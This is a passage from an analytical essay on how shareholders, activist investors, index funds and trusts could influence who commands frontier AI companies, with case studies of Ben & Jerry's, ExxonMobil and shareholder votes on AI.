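An investor might abolish the trust purely for money. The investor would buy enough shares to reach the threshold, remove the trust, appoint managers who cared only about profit, and sell once the share price rose. Such an investor need not want to command the AI and may not care who commands it afterwards.

Take the two-thirds threshold after Class F has lapsed. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion with the trust in place and would be worth $1.8 trillion without it, because the trust's directors turn down profitable work they consider dangerous. An investor who bought 44% of the company for $660 billion would have shares worth $792 billion once the trust was removed, a gain of $132 billion.

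The plan faces Grossman and Hart's free-rider problem. Shareholders would hold out for what their shares would be worth if the plan succeeded, and a 20% premium would use up the entire gain. At the 38% premium that Musk paid for Twitter, the investor would spend $911 billion on shares that would then be worth $792 billion. The same free riding that protects bad managers in an ordinary company would protect the mission here.

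The arrangement gives no protection against an investor who buys a few shares and persuades the other shareholders to vote to remove the trust. If removing it raised Anthropic's value by $300 billion, an investor with 1% of the company would gain $3 billion, and a campaign costs much less than that. The other shareholders would gain in proportion, without having to sell. A buyer who wanted command could wait for this investor's campaign to succeed and then bid for a company with ordinary elections.

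One remedy is to require agreement from many independent holders, so that no buyer could reach the threshold alone. Amazon, Google and one large fund would not be enough, however many shares they held between them.

Another option is to give large holders fewer votes per share, for example by counting the square root of each holding. If a buyer has 1 billion shares and 10,000 employees have 20,000 shares each, one share, one vote gives the buyer five times as many votes as all the employees combined. Under the square-root rule, the buyer has about 31,600 votes and the employees have 1.41 million. Using a logarithm instead would reduce the buyer's share of the votes even further.

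Both remedies depend on knowing who owns the shares. If the buyer divided the billion shares among 10,000 accounts, each account would have 100,000 shares and 316 votes. Together the accounts would have 3.16 million votes, more than twice as many as the employees. Brokers hold most American shares on behalf of their customers, so Anthropic would need reliable proof of who controlled each account. Employees are easier to identify, which may be a practical reason to give them a separate class of vote.

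### Ben & Jerry's and the case for letting investors remove a guardian

The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) think a mission guardian is workable if investors have a failsafe against it. According to Fortune (2026), they prefer Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. They do not think this removes the underlying conflict between mission and profit, and they cite an ice cream company as an example of what can go wrong.

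Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. When Unilever, a much larger consumer goods company, bid for it, the company had strong defences against a takeover. Some of its shares carried ten votes each, and its charitable foundation held stock that could block certain mergers. The directors still sold the company in 2000, for $326 million. The founders later said the law had left them no choice, which some legal scholars dispute.

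Unilever accepted the unusual condition that Ben & Jerry's would keep an independent board to protect its social mission and the integrity of its brand. Most of the board's members would be independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever would run the finances and operations and appoint the chief executive. The agreement did not give Unilever a simple way to dissolve the board if the two came into conflict.

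Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent board fell out in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever in protest. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which could continue the sales under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent board sued to stop the deal. A judge refused to suspend it, and the two sides settled that December.

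The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from speaking in support of Palestinian refugees. In March 2025 it alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, because of his commitment to the social mission. Greenfield resigned from the company in September, saying it had lost its independence. In December Unilever separated its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then limited service on the independent board to nine years, which made its long-serving chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible.

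The case for a failsafe is that these fights harmed everyone and nobody had an orderly way to end them. Unilever could not vote the guardian out, so it used its powers over the business and the chief executive. Investors who know they can remove a guardian in an extreme case have less reason to weaken it by other means, and may pay more for the shares. The guardian also has a reason not to alienate nearly all of them at once.

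OpenAI, whose investors cannot remove its Foundation, may be a second example. In June, Fortune published a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement if this structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. No such request has become public, but a guardian that investors cannot remove may still lose its powers in a negotiation when the company needs money.

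But Ben & Jerry's also gives reason to doubt that formal rights of removal decide these conflicts. Unilever had no simple right to dissolve the Ben & Jerry's board and still got its way on the Israeli business. It controlled the operations, and the board did not choose the chief executive. Anthropic's trust is much stronger in that respect, since its four directors can dismiss the chief executive. If the trust left those seats empty, or its directors did not know whose orders the AI followed, its position would be closer to that of the Ben & Jerry's board.

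Critics object that a failsafe leaves the mission for sale. Removing the trust would be most profitable when its directors were refusing something very lucrative, which is also when the public might need them most. Someone who wanted command of a superintelligence could then use investors' greed. Even well-meaning investors could go along if they were willing to believe that the trust had become too cautious.

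If no one could remove the trust, three trustees could fill it with allies and choose directors who put those allies in command of the AI. A shareholder supermajority might be the only lawful body able to stop them. Fried and Reiter are right that a guardian needs some check, but they were writing in the spring of 2026, before Anthropic gave its founders 50.1% of the general vote. If the founders and staff now hold the power to remove the trust, investors cannot sell that power to a bidder, but the founders could join with the staff to remove the only body that can dismiss them.

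## ExxonMobil's 2021 board election: what activist investors can do with small stakes

An *activist investor* is a shareholder with a minority stake who campaigns to change a company's board or policy, mostly by winning over other shareholders. In May 2021, a new fund called Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, and its nominees won three of the twelve seats on the company's board. If an AI company elects its board the same way, an investor with a small stake might gain influence over the command of a superintelligence for little more than the cost of a campaign.

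### How Engine No. 1 won three seats

Engine No. 1 went public with its demands in December 2020. According to InvestmentNews' *Exxon activist wins historic board seats* (2021), it wanted Exxon to diversify its business, tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests and produce a better climate plan. It nominated four directors. Its case to other investors was largely financial. It argued that Exxon had suffered years of slowing returns and mounting debt, and needed directors who knew the energy industry (Fortune, 2021). Exxon answered that it was ready for any change in energy use, and that the world would rely on oil and gas for decades.

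Many shareholders were already unhappy. Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist* noted that Exxon had lost more than $125 billion in market value in the four and a half years since Darren Woods became chief executive. MSCI's *Exxon Mobil* (2021) noted that few directors had held senior jobs in oil and gas, and that Exxon had borrowed more in 2020 than it paid out to shareholders.

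The fund won over large fund managers, public pension funds and *proxy advisers*, firms that advise investors how to vote (Skadden, *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean*, 2021). Offshore Energy reported that BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, held 6.7% of Exxon and backed three of the fund's four candidates. Exxon paused the meeting to seek more votes, but three of its own candidates still lost.

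Exxon was worth about $250 billion, so Engine No. 1's 0.02% stake was worth about $50 million. The fund expected to spend around $30 million on the contest, and Exxon's share price would have had to rise by 60% for the fund to earn that back on its own shares. Because of the free-rider problem, the other shareholders would have received 99.98% of any gain. But a famous victory can also attract clients to an investment firm, and those clients may be worth more to the firm than the profit on its shares.

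The ExxonMobil case is exceptional. According to Nordot, no activist hedge fund since at least 2013 had won a proxy contest while owning less than 0.1% of the company, and the smallest winning stake before this one was 0.6%.

### Persuading votes instead of buying them

Alexander Karsner was the third Engine No. 1 candidate to win a seat, and fewer than one in 1,400 of his votes came from Engine No. 1's own shares. He received 1,218 million votes, according to the certified count in ExxonMobil's *Form 8-K/A* (2021). Douglas Oberhelman, the Exxon candidate who came closest to keeping a seat, received 1,145 million. The difference of 73 million votes was 1.7% of all shares. BlackRock held about 284 million shares, so if it voted all of them for Karsner, it decided that seat.

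Shareholders also chose among the fund's candidates. Anders Runevad had earned investors a 480% return as head of the wind turbine maker Vestas, but received only 295 million votes.

By the earlier formula for contested elections, a challenger's own stake matters little. Holders of about 72% of Exxon's shares voted. At that turnout, a challenger with 0.02% of the votes needs 49.99% of the other votes cast, and a challenger with 14.9% needs about 38%. The larger stake would have cost roughly $37 billion at Exxon, a high price for twelve percentage points that a challenger might also gain by persuading a few large funds.

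But Engine No. 1 got less control than a buyer of the company would have. The other nine directors could outvote the three it had nominated. The fund could not give those three orders, because directors owe their duties to the company and not to whoever nominated them. The shareholders who had elected them could also replace them a year later.

Activists occasionally win a whole board. In 2014 the hedge fund Starboard Value replaced all twelve directors of Darden Restaurants while owning less than 10% of the company. If this happened at an AI company, the new board could decide who commands the AI. The challenger would first have to explain its plans to professional investors and their advisers, and American law forbids materially false statements in a proxy campaign. Someone who wanted command for private ends would therefore have to deceive a well-informed audience, while someone with enough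 money to buy control would need only shareholders willing to sell.

### What Exxon did afterwards

In January 2022 Exxon set a target of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The target didn't cover emissions from customers burning Exxon's fuel, which make up most of the emissions from oil. In October 2023, with all three of Engine No. 1's directors on its board, Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to keep their climate proposal off its ballot, and the investors withdrew the proposal.

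Shareholders who voted for the new directors to move Exxon away from oil had reason to be disappointed when it bought an oil producer. Those who wanted better returns and more knowledge of the industry may have been content, since the purchase was consistent with both aims. Engine No. 1 had won by appealing to both groups, so its victory did not settle which group the new directors should satisfy. An AI company's shareholders could likewise elect a "safety" candidate for several incompatible reasons.

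### Whether activists make companies shortsighted

Exxon is only one case, but economists have studied many campaigns by activist hedge funds. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) examines a set of American campaigns from 2001 to 2006. The funds got all or part of what they wanted in two thirds of them, usually without a public fight, and seldom sought control. When a campaign became public, the company's shares rose about 7% more than the market would explain, and they did not fall back over the next year. Afterward, the companies paid out more cash, performed better and replaced their chief executives more often. The change in chief executives matters most here, because the chief executive of an AI company may also be the person its AI obeys.

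Critics such as Martin Lipton, the lawyer who invented the poison pill, say activists raise the share price by making companies cut research and other long-term investments. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang tested this in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015) by following companies for five years after a campaign. They found no sign of the long-term damage critics describe, even after the kinds of campaign that companies resist most.

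That is decent evidence against the critics' general claim, but it leaves room for exceptions. Activists may pick companies that were about to recover anyway, so a good result after a campaign does not prove that the campaign caused it. The average can also look good even if a few companies suffered badly, and some research takes longer than five years to produce returns. A later review by Brav, Jiang and Kim covers more than 2,000 campaigns between 1994 and 2011, but it is not an independent check because two of its three authors also worked on both earlier studies.

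### How shareholders have voted on AI

Shareholders who cannot afford a contest for board seats can put a *shareholder proposal* to a vote. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a company must include a qualifying proposal in the documents it sends before its annual meeting. Most proposals are requests, usually for a report, so the board can refuse even if the proposal passes. At the 2021 meeting, Exxon's shareholders passed two proposals about its lobbying, with 56% and 64% of the vote.

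Proposals on AI have done worse. Arjuna Capital, one of the investors Exxon sued, led a campaign for reports on AI-generated misinformation. The first vote, at Microsoft in December 2023, drew 21% support (Fortune (2024)). In 2024 similar proposals won 45.7% of the votes cast by holders other than founders and insiders at Alphabet and 56.3% at Meta, according to *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) by Open MIC, a nonprofit that supports such campaigns. Open MIC gives 53.6% for Meta in another account. By either figure, most of the outside votes at Meta were in favour, but the proposal failed because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

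The table gives later results. The Microsoft figures come from PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* and *Report on AI Misinformation and Disinformation*, and from Microsoft's official totals (2025). The others come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026); *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which analyzes the company's filings; and *Meta AGM Results*, by the blogger Mr. CorpGov.

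| Company and year | Subject | Votes in favour | Estimate without founders' high-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | Sources of AI training data | 36.2% | No such shares |
| Microsoft, 2024 | AI misinformation | 18.7% | No such shares |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.3% | No such shares |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Use of data in AI | 13.4% | No such shares |
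| Amazon, 2026 | Effect of AI and data centres on emissions targets | 18.4% | No such shares |
| Meta, 2026 | Use of data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Use of data in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Making the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |

The last column shows a proposal's support among votes outside the high-vote class, calculated as *v* / (1 − *h*), where *v* is the fraction of all votes in favor and *h* is the fraction cast by high-vote shares. At Alphabet, *h* was about 67.6%, so a proposal that the founders opposed could not get more than 32.4%. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote received 31.1%, or about 96% of the votes outside the high-vote class. The calculation assumes that every high-vote share voted with the board against the proposal. If some did not, support among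 the other shares was lower than the table shows.

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The latest fall is probably a poor measure of shareholders' concern over AI, because proposals that came back in 2026 got almost the same support as before. Support for the one on emissions at Amazon went from 20.1% to 18.4%, and support for the one on AI data at Meta went from 9.9% to 10.2%. The average fell mainly because new proposals did badly, including one for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon that received 0.001%.

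Proposals can have some effect without passing. In October 2025 Alphabet set up a risk and compliance committee, and later cited it as a reason to reject the proposal about its audit committee. Nobody outside the company can tell whether shareholder pressure led to the new committee.

Microsoft's shareholders are due to vote again on 8 December 2026 on a proposal about customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services, including by armed forces. A Catholic order and 55 other shareholders, who together hold more than $300 million of stock, filed the proposal, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Of these proposals, it is the closest to the question of command because it concerns what powerful customers may do with the AI. In September 2025, Microsoft ended an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some services, GeekWire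 reported, after the Guardian had exposed the unit's surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Shareholders first voted on the issue three months later.

Shareholders may soon lose their federal right to put proposals on a company's ballot. In September the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own rules. Microsoft has agreed to keep accepting proposals through 2027 (Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*) as part of a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that has since filed the same demand at Oracle (Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Amazon's 2026 meeting suggests what other companies might do. The SEC had stopped reviewing companies' reasons for leaving proposals out, and none of the seven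 proposals that Amazon wanted to exclude reached a vote, compared with four of twelve the year before. Shareholders would still be able to nominate directors, but that costs far more.

### Whether activists would press for speed or for caution

Activist hedge funds might make the commander of a superintelligence deploy it faster, because they profit when the share price rises. Jana Partners, an activist fund, is pressing the payments company Fiserv to more than double its planned cost savings and adopt technology from Palantir, which sells data and AI software (Hedgeweek's *Jana presses Fiserv for bigger cost cuts and Palantir tech overhaul*). Fiserv uses AI rather than developing the most advanced models, but a fund could also press a developer to release a finished system that it was holding back for tests.

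Investors who want profit may also want less spending on AI. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose 74% to $91.4 billion in 2025, while its spending on share buybacks fell 27%. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the group's proposals asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to report what their AI investments earn. If hedge funds campaigned on the same issue and won, the companies might build fewer data centres and develop their next models more slowly. An activist seeking profit could therefore speed up the release of one system but delay the next.

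Activists might instead make a commander more careful when carelessness threatens the share price through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Engine No. 1 showed that an argument about long-term risk can win if large investors think the risk will cost them money. But shareholders bear only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose an AI company is worth $3 trillion, and its shareholders own nothing else that a disaster would damage. Releasing a system six months early would add $60 billion to the company's value, but it would also carry a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company and does $100 trillion of damage to everyone else. The shareholders' expected loss is $30 billion, so they gain $30 billion on average by releasing early, while the rest of the world has an expected loss of $1 trillion. Shareholders would do better by waiting only if the chance of disaster were above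 about 2%.

The votes so far do not suggest that investors will insist on much more caution than boards choose. Even excluding the founders' shares, only about one vote in nine at Alphabet favoured making its audit committee responsible for AI. Some investors may have wanted oversight, but not from the audit committee, since audit committees already have much to do.

Activists have a clearer reason to oppose a commander who uses the AI for private ends. If a chief executive uses computing power for a personal political project, the shareholders pay for it and get nothing back. A profit-seeking fund would want to know who can instruct the AI and who checks those instructions, and the public should want to know too. None of the proposals in the table raised these questions. But shareholders cannot easily see such misuse from outside, and Engine No. 1 needed almost six months from its first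 public demands to the vote. A campaign that long would give a commander time to use the AI to help the existing directors win.

### Which AI companies an activist could reach

A campaign can threaten a board only if the challenger has some chance of persuading the people whose votes could remove it.

| Company | Whose votes choose most of the board |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon | Ordinary shareholders |
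| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with 52.7% of the votes between them |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with 60.8% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation |

Alphabet's two founders can keep activists from winning a board election only while they agree. Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%. If they backed rival slates and turnout matched 2026, the slate Page backed would need about 47% of the remaining votes to win. An activist could then decide the election by persuading enough outside shareholders to support one slate. Similarly, a split among Anthropic's founders would give its Class A holders a say over three seats.

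Microsoft is the most important of the open companies because it builds its own models and has access to OpenAI's until 2032. It has one class of stock with one vote per share, and no founder could block a challenger. Its directors are secure for now, since each won at least 91% of the vote in 2025. Exxon's board lost after years of poor returns, and an activist at Microsoft would probably need to point to a similar failure. The activist would then have to convince the large fund managers, many of which also own shares in Microsoft's competitors.

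## Index funds: the same owners in competing AI companies

The fund managers whose votes an activist would need at Microsoft also own large stakes in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. *Common ownership* means that the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies. If a few managers cast enough votes at several AI companies, they could help decide who commands a superintelligence at any of them. They might also give the companies less reason to race, because a fund that owns two competitors gains little when one beats the other.

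### How index funds come to own every large company

An *index* is a published list of shares with a weight for each one. An *index fund* pools savers' money and buys the shares on such a list, roughly in proportion to their weights. If Nvidia and Microsoft are both on the list, the fund's managers buy both without deciding which is the better investment, and they have to keep both even if they dislike what one company does with its AI.

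Savers like index funds because they are cheap and tend to earn more after fees than funds whose managers pick shares. Index funds held 4% of the money in equity mutual funds in 1995 and 34% in 2015 (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019, *The Specter of the Giant Three*). Running costs grow more slowly than a fund's size, so the biggest managers can charge the least. Three American firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, dominate the business.

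A saver owns part of an index fund, but the fund owns the shares and has the votes. A teacher who saves for retirement this way may have money in nearly every listed AI company without having a say in any of them. Staff at the management firm generally recommend how to vote, and cast the votes once the fund's directors or trustees approve. Some large institutions, such as pension funds, have BlackRock manage their shares in separate accounts and keep the votes themselves.

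### How quickly SpaceX and Anthropic joined the Nasdaq-100

Index funds used to wait months before buying shares in a newly listed company. The Nasdaq-100, an index of the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, required a wait of three months to a year. It also required at least 10% of a company's shares to be available for public trading.

Nasdaq relaxed both rules on 1 May 2026. A company whose market value would rank among the index's top 40 can now join after 15 trading days, with no minimum on publicly traded shares (CME Group, *The SpaceX Mega IPO*). Companies with few traded shares can also receive extra weight in the index. SpaceX's advisers had asked Nasdaq and other index providers for faster entry, according to a Reuters report cited in The Deep Dive's *Did Nasdaq Rewrite Its Index Rules for SpaceX?* (2026). Nasdaq had a commercial reason to agree because exchanges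 compete for large listings. SpaceX later chose to list on Nasdaq.

SpaceX began trading on 12 June and joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July (The Pulse of NH's *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026)). Anthropic began trading on 19 November and is due to join on 21 December (MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026)). The S&P 500 kept its stricter rules, which require a year of trading and four profitable quarters in a row (Quartz, 2026), so SpaceX cannot join before June 2027 or Anthropic before November 2027.

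Early entry to the Nasdaq-100 leads index funds to buy billions of dollars of Anthropic stock, but those shares carry a small fraction of the votes. Funds with more than $800 billion in assets track the index. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) gives a lower estimate of their purchases than JPMorgan, which expects more than $12 billion (Parekh (2026), in *AI*). At the closing price of $121.04 on 3 December, $12 billion would buy about 99 million shares, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's Class A stock and less than half a percent of its general vote.

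Funds that choose their own shares may end up with much the same holdings as index funds. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, Axios expects most institutional investors to buy all the big AI companies instead of betting on one winner.

### How many votes the three managers cast

In 2021, BlackRock held 7.7% of the shares of the typical S&P 500 company, Vanguard held 9.7% and State Street held 4.5%, according to *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2022). These firms nearly always vote, while the holders of about 27% of the other shares do not. Their combined 21.9% of the shares therefore gave them about 27.5% of the votes cast.

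The last column of the table below shows how much support a slate of directors would need from other voters if all three firms backed it. The figures for 2007 and 2021 are medians, and the projections are averages.

| Year | The three firms' part of the shares | Their part of the votes cast | Support needed from other voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 10.8% | 12.5% | 43% |
| 2021 | 21.9% | 27.5% | 31% |
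| 2028 (projected) | 27.6% | 34.3% | 24% |
| 2038 (projected) | 33.4% | 40.8% | 16% |

The projections extrapolate from growth between 2008 and 2017. BlackRock's then vice chairman, Barbara Novick, objected that investors' tastes change and that several of the largest managers of 1990 no longer exist. The three firms' share of the votes was 27.7% in 2019 and slightly lower in 2021, so the trend may already have slowed. However, Harvard Law School's *Outsized control and outsized risk*, an article about a 2023 book by the law professor John Coates, describes the three as on track to own half of all American stock within 15 years, far above Bebchuk and Hirst's 33%.

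Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are all in the S&P 500. The next table shows the firms' estimated votes at each company, assuming they hold the typical 2021 stake in its ordinary voting shares. Their actual holdings will differ somewhat.

| Company | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | 9.8% | 12.0% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Alphabet | 3.2% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
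| Meta | 3.0% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 8.5% |

The founders of Alphabet and Meta can outvote all the funds combined, as Musk can at SpaceX. The funds therefore matter most at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. A hostile bidder for Microsoft might need the votes of half of all its shares to approve a merger, as Musk did at Twitter. The bidder could get more than two fifths of the votes it needed by persuading three firms.

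### Whether the managers would use their votes

In *The Future of Corporate Governance Part I*, Coates predicts that roughly twelve individuals will soon have practical power over most American public companies, which he calls the "problem of twelve". Someone who wanted command of an AI company could then focus on winning over those few people. They could also influence several competing AI companies at once, which no ordinary takeover would allow.

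Bebchuk and Hirst have nearly the opposite worry, that the managers will do too little with their votes, because the managers pay for any work they do to improve a company but their clients receive almost all of the gain. Suppose a manager charges 0.05% a year and holds 8% of an AI company worth $3 trillion. If the manager's work raises the company's value by 1%, the clients gain $2.4 billion, but the manager's fees rise by only $1.2 million a year. A serious investigation of who can instruct the company's AI might cost more than that.

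The managers also have reasons to side with a company's executives. Those executives may choose who runs the company's retirement plan, and opposing them too often could lead politicians to restrict the managers' power. Bebchuk and Hirst conclude that index funds are too deferential, which leaves executives with less to fear from other shareholders. A chief executive who misused a superintelligence might then keep the funds' support until the misuse became obvious, when it could be too late to vote the executive out.

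Index fund managers sometimes back a challenge to a company's board. At Exxon, they supported some of Engine No. 1's candidates, but Engine No. 1 had already nominated the candidates and campaigned for them, so the managers only had to vote. This suggests they are more likely to decide a contest over who commands a superintelligence than to start one.

The argument from low fees, however, counts only what the management firm earns. A senior official at the firm who could trade its votes for influence over a superintelligence would gain something that fees do not measure. Such a deal would breach the firm's duties to its clients, and a strange vote at a famous company would attract attention. Still, weak financial incentives are less reassuring when the private benefits of control could be so large.

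### Whether common owners weaken competition

In the usual theory of common ownership, a company's managers care about their own profits and also, to some degree, about a competitor's. If λ is the weight they give to a dollar of the competitor's profit, company A's managers try to maximise

profit of A + λ × profit of B.

With λ = 0 the companies compete as complete strangers, and with λ = 1 they behave as if they had merged. To calculate λ, economists often assume that managers weigh each shareholder's interests by that shareholder's votes. If shareholder *k* has a fraction *v* of A's votes, *a* of A's profits and *b* of B's profits, then

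λ = (sum of *v* × *b* over all shareholders) / (sum of *v* × *a* over all shareholders).

Suppose index funds own 20% of both companies, a founder owns 20% of A and none of B, and every other holding in A is tiny. With one share, one vote, the top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The bottom is 0.04 for the funds plus 0.04 for the founder, so λ is 0.5. Without the founder, λ would be 1, and A's managers would value B's profits as much as A's even though the funds own only a fifth of A. This seems too strong, and it follows from the assumption that the many small shareholders, who together own most of A, have almost no influence. If the founder had all of A's votes, λ would be zero no matter how much of both companies the funds owned.

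The best-known evidence comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared fares on American routes as the overlap among the airlines' owners changed. They estimated that common ownership raised fares by about 3% to 7%. To test whether common ownership caused the increase, they also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. The purchase changed the overlap for reasons unrelated to any particular route.

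Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalysed this evidence in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The original measure combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route. They found that the link to fares came from the passenger shares, not from ownership. Passenger shares and fares can move together for many reasons, such as when an airline becomes more popular, gains passengers and raises its prices. The airline studies are therefore weak support for the idea that shared owners raise prices.

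Common ownership may affect research differently from prices. Ángel López and Xavier Vives, in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (2019), modelled companies that spend money on research to cut their costs and whose competitors can use some of what they discover. In the model, more common ownership reduces research when little of the knowledge spreads, because each company's success mostly hurts the others. It increases research when enough of the knowledge spreads, because the owners also profit from what the competitors learn.

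### A race between two AI companies

The following example applies the same reasoning to AI. Its numbers are invented, and the airline studies do not test it because they measured fares in a mature industry.

Companies A and B are racing to build a superintelligence, and the winner's shareholders will receive profits worth $1,000 billion. Each company has a 50% chance. If A spends another $50 billion, its chance rises to 60% and B's falls to 40%. A's expected profits rise by $100 billion and B's fall by $100 billion. A's managers therefore value the extra spending at

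100 − 50 − 100λ billion dollars.

With separate owners this is $50 billion, so A spends the money. B faces the same choice and spends too, so both companies are back at a 50% chance after spending a combined $100 billion. An investor who owns both would have preferred that neither spend. If λ is above 0.5, A's managers don't spend the money.

Now suppose the $50 billion pays for research that B can learn from, raising A's expected profits by $40 billion and B's by $30 billion. Separate owners would reject the project, while common owners would approve it if λ is above one third.

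| What A's $50bn pays for | Effect on A's profits before the cost | Effect on B's profits | Value to A's managers at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better chance of winning | +$100bn | −$100bn | +$50bn | $0 | −$50bn |
| Research that B can also use | +$40bn | +$30bn | −$10bn | +$5bn | +$20bn |

So common owners would reduce spending that mainly helps one company win at another's expense, and increase spending on knowledge that competitors can use. Methods for making AI safer may belong in the second group, if companies publish them. But so would a faster training method that leaks, which could bring a superintelligence sooner for everybody.

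Nvidia complicates this because the same funds own it and it sells chips to many of the competitors. If Nvidia earned $20 billion of profit from A's extra $50 billion, and A's managers also gave Nvidia's profits a weight of 0.5, the first project would be worth $10 billion to them instead of nothing, and they would go ahead. So shared owners have less reason to want a slower race when they also own the competitors' suppliers.

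A chief executive who expects to command the superintelligence may value that far more than any dividend, and so may race even when shareholders would prefer not to. Common ownership has not stopped AI companies from spending heavily so far. Alphabet greatly increased its capital expenditure in 2025, although the three big fund managers have owned large stakes in both it and Microsoft for years. It might have spent even more if the two companies had had separate owners.

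### Owners who would also pay for a disaster

Common owners have a stronger reason for caution if a disaster at one AI company would damage the rest of their portfolio. In the earlier example of a hasty release, shareholders gained $60 billion by accepting a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out their $3 trillion company and do $100 trillion of damage to everyone else.

Suppose $40 trillion of the damage would fall on other listed companies. Investors who owned the same fraction of every company would bear that loss too. Their expected loss would be 1% of $43 trillion, or $430 billion, against the same gain of $60 billion. They should want the company to wait whenever the chance of disaster is above about 0.14%, compared with 2% for investors who own only the AI company.

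This is probably the best argument for index funds to vote actively on AI. But the funds would still ignore harm to people outside the stock market, and they have the weak incentives that Bebchuk and Hirst describe. Their clients might gain hundreds of billions of dollars from a safer decision, while the managers would earn a tiny fraction of that for pressing the company to make it.

### Passing the votes to savers

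*The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the big managers have begun to let some clients choose how to vote, in response to political and public pressure. By June 2022, clients with a quarter of the eligible money in BlackRock's index share funds, or about 11% of all the money in those funds, had joined its programme. Some of them give instructions only on selected votes and leave the rest to BlackRock.

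The Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Vanguard, which ended the firm's part in a lawsuit led by Texas, requires Vanguard to make reasonable efforts to expand its own programme by the end of June 2027. The funds offering the choice must together hold at least half of the American shares Vanguard manages directly, and the firm must keep offering the choice until mid-2032.

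These programmes may not spread the votes very far. If Vanguard casts 12% of a company's votes, half of them become eligible, and clients with a quarter of the eligible shares take part, Vanguard loses control of only 1.5% of the company's votes. Clients choose from a menu of voting policies, and Vanguard's menu must include an option to vote as the company's management recommends. If many clients picked that option without thinking about who commands the AI, an AI company's board could become harder to remove.

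### The Texas lawsuit and the limits on pressure

Texas and ten other states brought the theory of common ownership to court in November 2024, when they sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The states alleged that the three asset managers, partly by joining climate groups, had used their stakes in competing coal producers to make them all produce less, and that this raised coal prices. The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* records the main steps of the case.

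American antitrust law forbids investors from buying or using shares in a way that reduces competition, but exempts those who hold them purely as an investment. In August 2025 the judge let most of the states' case go ahead. He found that the managers did not qualify for the exemption at that stage, because the states had described dozens of examples of pressure, including votes against coal companies' directors. He was deciding only whether the accusation was plausible enough to continue, and the states still had to prove it.

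The case matters for AI because an agreement among the big fund managers to slow a dangerous race would closely resemble the alleged coal scheme. The managers would be using their stakes in competing companies to make all of them produce less, at least for a time. They could say they wanted to prevent a disaster, but the states in the coal case argued that concern about climate change did not excuse an illegal agreement. The managers' lawyers would probably advise against such an agreement unless the law changed.

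Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years it may not

- try to direct a company's strategy or operations;
- nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals or ask other shareholders for proxies;
- sell shares, or threaten to, in order to make a company act.

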